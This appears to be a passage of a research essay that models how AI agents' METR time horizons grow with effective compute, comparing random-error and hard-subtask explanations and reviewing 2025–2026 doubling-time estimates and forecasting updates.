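The best way to tell whether agents lack skills or feedback would be to give them the same task with and without a check. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores the same work. This shows that automatic tests miss some faults, but not whether the agents could have fixed those faults if they had known about them.

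For the evaluation-design task, METR's staff could tell an agent whether each design was good enough and let it try again. They would have to avoid explaining what was wrong, since that might supply judgement the agent lacked. An agent that succeeded 36% of the time and failed only through random slips would produce a good design within five attempts 89% of the time. An agent without the necessary judgement would keep failing.

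Researchers could also remove the check from a task that normally has one. For example, agents could write a series of Lean proofs without running Lean, and the researchers could check the proofs afterwards. If small errors are the main problem, the mistakes should be scattered across the proofs and change from run to run, and a longer series should be much less likely to be error-free. If hard steps are the main problem, the agents should get nearly all the routine proofs right and fail at the same few theorems each time.

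## How horizons should grow with ability and compute under each view

Horizons should lengthen as small errors become rarer if those errors are why agents fail, or as fewer steps remain out of reach if agents fail at hard steps. Researchers usually measure what goes into a model by its effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. A method that gets the same results with half the computing power doubles effective compute.

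### When errors become rarer

On the step-counting view, the 50% horizon is about 0.693/*h* steps, where *h* is the chance of a fatal error at each step. Suppose *h* falls as a power of effective compute:

$$h = h_0\,C^{-\alpha} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n_{50} \approx \frac{0.693}{h_0}\,C^{\alpha}$$

Here *C* is effective compute as a multiple of a starting model's, *h*₀ is the starting model's error rate, and α sets how fast errors fall. Every tenfold increase in *C* multiplies the horizon by 10^α, which is 3.16 if α is 0.5. A model that starts with a 1% error rate has a horizon of 69 steps, which grows to 219 steps after one tenfold increase, 693 after two and 2,192 after three.

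Better recovery can account for part of this growth, because only errors the agent fails to repair are fatal. If each tenfold increase makes errors 44% rarer and also cuts the unrepaired share by 44%, fatal errors fall by 68%, enough to multiply the horizon by 3.16.

Horizons grow even faster if the hazard rate falls with task length. With a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6, halving the risk at every length multiplies the horizon by about 3.2 instead of 2.

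These calculations assume that errors can become as rare as we like. Some errors may not depend on the model, such as those that follow when a tool returns wrong data without warning. If such errors set a minimum rate, *h*min, the horizon is

$$n_{50} \approx \frac{0.693}{h_{\min}+h_0\,C^{-\alpha}}$$

and can never exceed 0.693/*h*min. With a floor of 0.1%, the limit is 693 steps. The first tenfold increase multiplies the horizon by 2.6, but the fourth multiplies it by only 1.2.

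### When fewer steps are out of reach

In Sourbut's pool of subtasks, the horizon is about 0.693 divided by the share of the pool that the agent can't do. That share is the fraction of subtasks with a difficulty *d* above the agent's ability *a*:

$$n_{50} \approx \frac{0.693}{P(d>a)}$$

Horizon growth therefore depends on how common very difficult subtasks are. Suppose ability rises by one point with each tenfold increase in effective compute, and 1% of the subtasks in the pool are too hard for the agent at the start.

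With an exponential tail, each extra point of ability brings the same proportion of the remaining subtasks within reach. If each tenfold increase in compute brings 68% of them within reach, the horizon grows 3.16-fold each time, without limit.

If the pool has a maximum difficulty, an agent whose ability exceeds it can do everything in the pool. Suppose the difficulties of the impossible 1% are spread evenly over the next four points of ability, and each tenfold increase in compute adds one point. The share out of reach then falls to 0.75%, 0.5%, 0.25% and zero. Each increase multiplies the horizon by more than the last one did, and the fourth makes it infinite.

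A heavy tail includes a few subtasks far harder than the rest. For example, the share of subtasks out of reach might be 1% divided by (1 + *x*)² after *x* tenfold increases. The first tenfold increase would bring three-quarters of those subtasks within reach, but the fourth would bring in only 36% of those that remained.

The table shows the 50% horizon in each case, counted in steps or subtasks. The last column is for the step-counting agent with an error floor of 0.1%.

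| Tenfold increases in effective compute | Exponential tail | Maximum difficulty | Heavy tail | Small errors with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 69 | 69 | 63 |
| 1 | 219 | 92 | 277 | 166 |
| 2 | 693 | 138 | 623 | 346 |
| 3 | 2,192 | 277 | 1,109 | 526 |
| 4 | 6,931 | Infinite | 1,733 | 630 |

Horizons can also grow at an accelerating rate without becoming infinite. If step difficulties follow a bell curve and each tenfold increase in compute raises ability by a quarter of a standard deviation, successive increases multiply the horizon by 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.4.

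The exponential-tail column is identical to the path of a step-counting agent with no floor. If ability is the logarithm of *C* to base 10, a tail that shrinks by a constant factor per point of ability gives

$$P(d>a) = h_0\,10^{-\alpha a} = h_0\,C^{-\alpha}$$

which is the formula for the error rate in the step-counting model. Even perfect measurements of horizons and compute could not separate the two explanations if horizons followed this path.

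### Why the shape of the tail depends on the scale

Whether a tail is exponential or heavy depends on the scale we use for ability. Suppose we had measured ability by *C*, so that the models in the table had abilities of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 instead of 0 to 4. In the exponential case, going from an ability of 1 to 2 would make 29% of the still-impossible subtasks possible, while going from 100 to 101 would do so for only 0.5%. The same subtasks have a heavy tail on this scale, but the predicted horizon for any amount of compute is unchanged.

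Real ability scales involve similar choices. Epoch AI estimates models' abilities from their results on many benchmarks, assuming an S-shaped curve for each question. It sets the zero and unit of its scale by assigning fixed values to one question of median difficulty. Researchers have to measure whether ability on such a scale rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

Difficulty doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes a human, either. Nguyen and Fithian found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so an agent whose ability improved steadily would pass through that range quickly. Its horizon would seem to grow faster and then slow down again.

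### Can a horizon become infinite?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", published the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* in 2025. The model includes a parameter for how hard each doubling of the coding horizon is relative to the one before. The project calls this parameter *d*, but we use δ to avoid confusion with difficulty. If δ is 1, every doubling takes the same proportional increase in effective compute. Doublings get easier if δ is below 1 and harder if it is above 1.

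Suppose the next doubling takes *g* tenfold increases in effective compute. The one after it takes δ*g*, the next takes δ²*g*, and so on. When δ is below 1, infinitely many doublings take only a finite amount of compute:

$$g+\delta g+\delta^2 g+\dots=\frac{g}{1-\delta}$$

If *g* is one-third, three doublings at the current rate would take one tenfold increase. The horizon then becomes infinite after 4.2 tenfold increases with δ = 0.92 and after 2.2 with δ = 0.85, but never with δ = 1.

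On the hardest-subtask view, δ describes the tail of the difficulty distribution. It is 1 for an exponential tail and about 1.41 in the table's heavy-tail column. In the maximum-difficulty column it is 0.5, because going from 69 to 138 subtasks takes two tenfold increases and going from 138 to 277 takes one. So the project and its critics disagree partly about whether subtask difficulty has a maximum.

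Small changes in δ move the project's forecasts by years. A critic on LessWrong tried different values in the project's model. With the default settings, raising δ from 0.92 to 1 moved the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to match a 2027 scenario, raising it from 0.85 to 1 moved the date from December 2027 to November 2034.

The project expects δ to be below 1 because AI should eventually be able to do any task that people can do, probably more than 80% of the time. Its success rate would then stay above 80% at every task length, so its 80% horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must speed up at some point.

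The critic replied that this argument assumes agents fail because they lack ability. The post compares solving a problem to searching a tree of possible chess moves. A strong player ignores most bad branches and notices good ones that a weaker player would miss, so greater skill can make up for a large number of branches. But a deep tree requires many moves in a row, and each adds a chance of random error. Similarly, programming a video game with many levels allows more errors than programming one with two, even if no level is harder. If every step carries some risk of an error the agent can't repair, its success rate will approach zero as tasks get longer, so every horizon will be finite.

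Combining the two kinds of failure shows how this would limit growth. If a random fatal error also occurs at 0.01% of steps, the horizon in the maximum-difficulty case is about

$$n_{50} \approx \frac{0.693}{P(d>a)+0.0001}$$

After three tenfold increases, the horizon is 266 subtasks. After the fourth, no subtask is too hard for the agent, and the horizon jumps to 6,931 subtasks, where it stays unless random errors become rarer. The critic expects a similar sequence if ability is now the main limit, with horizon growth accelerating until random errors become the main limit. If they already are, the critic expects ordinary exponential growth.

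The reply is correct that a constant risk of fatal error rules out an infinite horizon, but a finite horizon could still be longer than any project people care about. Reliable checks would also let agents complete projects much longer than their horizons.

People don't have infinite horizons by this measure either. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so an agent could match people at every length and still have a finite 80% horizon. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for comparing agents with people at each length instead of using a fixed success rate. For example, we could ask at what length an agent succeeds half as often as a person. If the person has a constant hazard of λ*H* and the agent a higher one of λ*A*, that length is

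$$t = \frac{0.693}{\lambda_A-\lambda_H}$$

If the person's hazard is 1% an hour and the agent's is 1.1%, the agent's ordinary 50% horizon is 63 hours, but its horizon relative to the person, meaning the task length at which it succeeds half as often as the person does, is 693 hours. If the hazards were equal, the relative horizon would be infinite, even though both would still make random errors.

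According to the post, these relative horizons depend heavily on how well the people in METR's data performed. With a stronger human baseline, its estimate of when agents would match people moved from early to late 2026.

### How the AI Futures Project's forecasts changed

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) shortened its estimates of the current doubling time of horizons from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, also lowered the 80% horizon that an AI would need to automate coding fully, from three years to one. The lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at one doubling every four months. His median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

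By August the group had looked for alternatives. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would be. People also disagreed strongly about whether horizons should accelerate as effective compute grows, so their predictions differed greatly. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

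In the November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) don't list horizon extrapolation among their methods. They instead extrapolate AI's research judgement, the speed-up that AI company staff report, and the share of Anthropic's research tasks at different levels of automation. They also relate research speed-ups to scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities and use a simple model by Tom Davidson. In another method, they run their full model and keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

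All the forecasters in the update now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Disagreement about δ may still affect the full model's results, but these forecasts depend much less than the group's original ones on whether a coding horizon can become infinite.

### Doubling times from 2019 to 2026

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated 3.6 months.

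| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, for 2019–2025 | 212 days | 3.3-fold |
| Greenblatt, for 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| Greenblatt, for 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's older suite, since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| METR's revised suite, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

These estimates cover different periods and tasks, so differences between rows don't all reflect changes in the speed of progress. Just replacing some tasks raised the estimated yearly growth since 2024 from 10-fold to 17-fold. Estimates for long tasks are especially uncertain because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its revised suite.

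Comparing later results with a forecast Cotra made in January 2026 also suggests that horizons have been doubling faster than every seven months. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra's median guess was 24 hours. By early March, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. Later models have horizons of about a working week, which is three doublings above Claude Opus 4.5's in roughly a year, or about one doubling every four months, although METR measured the later models on a different set of tasks.

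Errors in human completion times affect the growth rate of horizons much less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of METR's analysis. An error that doubles every recorded time also doubles every horizon, so it leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that varies with task length does affect it. For instance, if METR used stronger people for harder tasks, tasks that are really ten times as long might look only eight times as long. The measured doubling time would then be about 11% longer than the true one. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for this bias and has asked METR for it.

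The statistical method also has a modest effect on the estimated doubling time. The correction to METR's fitting procedure lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and METR notes that it had a smaller effect on earlier models. If horizons had grown tenfold in a year, and a correction lowered the newest by 20% but left the oldest unchanged, the estimated doubling time would rise from 3.6 to 4 months.

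A few long tasks can also influence the trend. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet had an estimated horizon of only 59 minutes. It attributes the low estimate to the model's complete failure on the few tasks lasting two to four hours.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four growth models that predict METR's results about equally well but disagree strongly about what comes next. The doubling parameter δ illustrates why. If the first doubling takes a third of a tenfold increase in effective compute, five doublings take 1.67 tenfold increases with δ = 1 and 1.42 with δ = 0.92. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in recent horizons, but the horizon reaches infinity at a finite level of compute only on the δ = 0.92 path.

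Horizons may also grow at a different rate in everyday work than on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that 80% horizons for work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend. Real work may contain more subtasks that models can't yet do, or more errors that go undetected. But four months is a short time over which to estimate a trend.

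### What the link with compute can show

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* cites a finding by Whitfill and colleagues that compute and horizons both historically grew three- to fourfold a year. Effective compute, which also includes better algorithms, grew about tenfold a year. If horizons grew 3.3-fold while effective compute grew tenfold, α was about 0.52, close to the 0.5 in the earlier examples.

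Whitfill and colleagues argue that horizon growth should be proportional to compute growth, because companies need compute to develop better algorithms as well as to train models. If so, slower compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress. If OpenAI's compute grows as the company projects, one-month horizons at 80% reliability could arrive seven years later than under a simple extrapolation.

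The historical match is weaker evidence for this relationship than it looks, because any two quantities that grow at steady rates will fit a power law, whether or not one causes the other. A better test would compare models trained at the same time with different amounts of compute, or look at what happens to horizons when compute growth changes.

The recent speed-up in horizon growth, to about tenfold a year, is partly such a test. If effective compute has continued to grow tenfold a year too, α has risen from about 0.5 to 1. We would expect that rise if agents were approaching a maximum difficulty or if difficulties followed a bell curve. It would also happen if agents' errors began to fall faster with compute. Alternatively, α may not have changed, and effective compute may have been growing faster than people estimated.

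Part of the speed-up might come from METR's choice of tasks. Leading models passed through the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shortly before Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 59 minutes in early 2025. This could have made their horizons grow unusually fast around 2024. It can't explain the growth since then, because leading horizons have all been longer than 30 minutes.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

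Sourbut explains growth by the amount of relevant training data. An agent is more likely to know how to do a subtask if its training included many similar ones. If the share of subtasks out of reach falls exponentially with time while data grows exponentially, that share must fall as a power of the data:

$$h = h_0\left(\frac{D}{D_0}\right)^{-\gamma}$$

Here *D* is the amount of relevant data, *D*₀ is the amount at the start, and γ sets how much extra data helps. Sourbut compares this with Moore's law, which describes how the number of transistors on a chip grows over time, and Wright's law, which says that costs fall by a similar proportion each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law can predict how a slowdown in production affects costs, and a law relating horizons to data could likewise predict what happens when data grows more slowly.

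In mathematics and programming, developers can generate data by having models practise on problems that a computer checks. Sourbut estimates that this practice has been growing about tenfold a year but can't keep up that pace for long, because it uses more and more of companies' computing power. Growth might drop to around fourfold a year as soon as 2026, and eventually to about 1.5-fold, the rate at which hardware improves.

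Sourbut doesn't convert these figures into doubling times, but they follow from the formula. If horizons and relevant data both grow tenfold a year now, γ is 1 and horizons double every 3.6 months. If data growth slowed to fourfold a year, horizons would double every six months, and at 1.5-fold a year they would double about every 20 months. Sourbut accepts that training methods which need fewer examples would change the power law. Extra data in one field may help little in another, so horizons could keep growing quickly in software but slowly in, say, medical research.

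*METR Time Horizons* also predicts a slowdown, because it attributes the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning. Companies could expand this kind of training much faster than their total compute while it used only a small share of that compute. If reinforcement learning started at 5% of training compute and grew tenfold a year while the total grew fourfold, it would take up all the training compute in a little over three years. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total.

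The post predicted that growth would return to one doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. Even after that slowdown, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times longer than if they had doubled every seven months throughout.

A commenter on the post saw some support for this account in 80% horizons, which seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly as companies expanded reinforcement learning, and return to their earlier rate of growth after o3. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the 50% horizon more than the 80% horizon, but according to the discussion and some METR staff, at least part of the difference is due to noise.

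Greenblatt provides some evidence against attributing all the progress to reinforcement learning. In August 2025, after companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4, progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate and had included no very large jumps. Greenblatt had thought 8-hour horizons were plausible by then if this expansion worked well, but GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes.

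The November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months shows no return to the old trend so far. Growth could still slow in 2027, but a doubling time fitted to several years of results would take a while to show it.

### Why acceleration over time fits both views

Suppose that the horizon is proportional to *C*^α. If effective compute grows by a factor *G* each year, the doubling time in months is

$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{12\,\log_{10}2}{\alpha\,\log_{10}G}$$

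With α = 0.52, tenfold yearly growth in effective compute gives a doubling time of about seven months. If effective compute begins to grow 100-fold a year, the doubling time falls to about 3.5 months, even though the errors and the difficulty of the tasks haven't changed. The formula is the same for step counting and for an exponential tail, so a falling doubling time is weak evidence about why agents fail unless we know that effective compute has been growing steadily.

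There is evidence that it hasn't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone multiplies the rate of progress by 1.7.

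These figures are uncertain. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that was key to its conclusions, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. But if the estimate is roughly right, doubling times could halve without any change in α.

Plotting horizons against effective compute instead of dates would remove this problem only if researchers measured effective compute independently of model performance. They often judge how much an algorithm has improved by how well the resulting models perform. If they count every unexpected jump in performance as extra effective compute, the plot will show steady growth however hard the remaining steps are.

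Researchers could avoid this circularity by training a family of models with the same method on known amounts of compute. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the horizon by more than the last, a shrinking number of hard steps would be a natural explanation. A step-counting account could also explain this result, but only if the rate of fatal errors fell faster than a power of compute, perhaps because larger models also repaired more of their mistakes. Measuring error and repair rates separately for each model would show whether fatal errors fell that fast.
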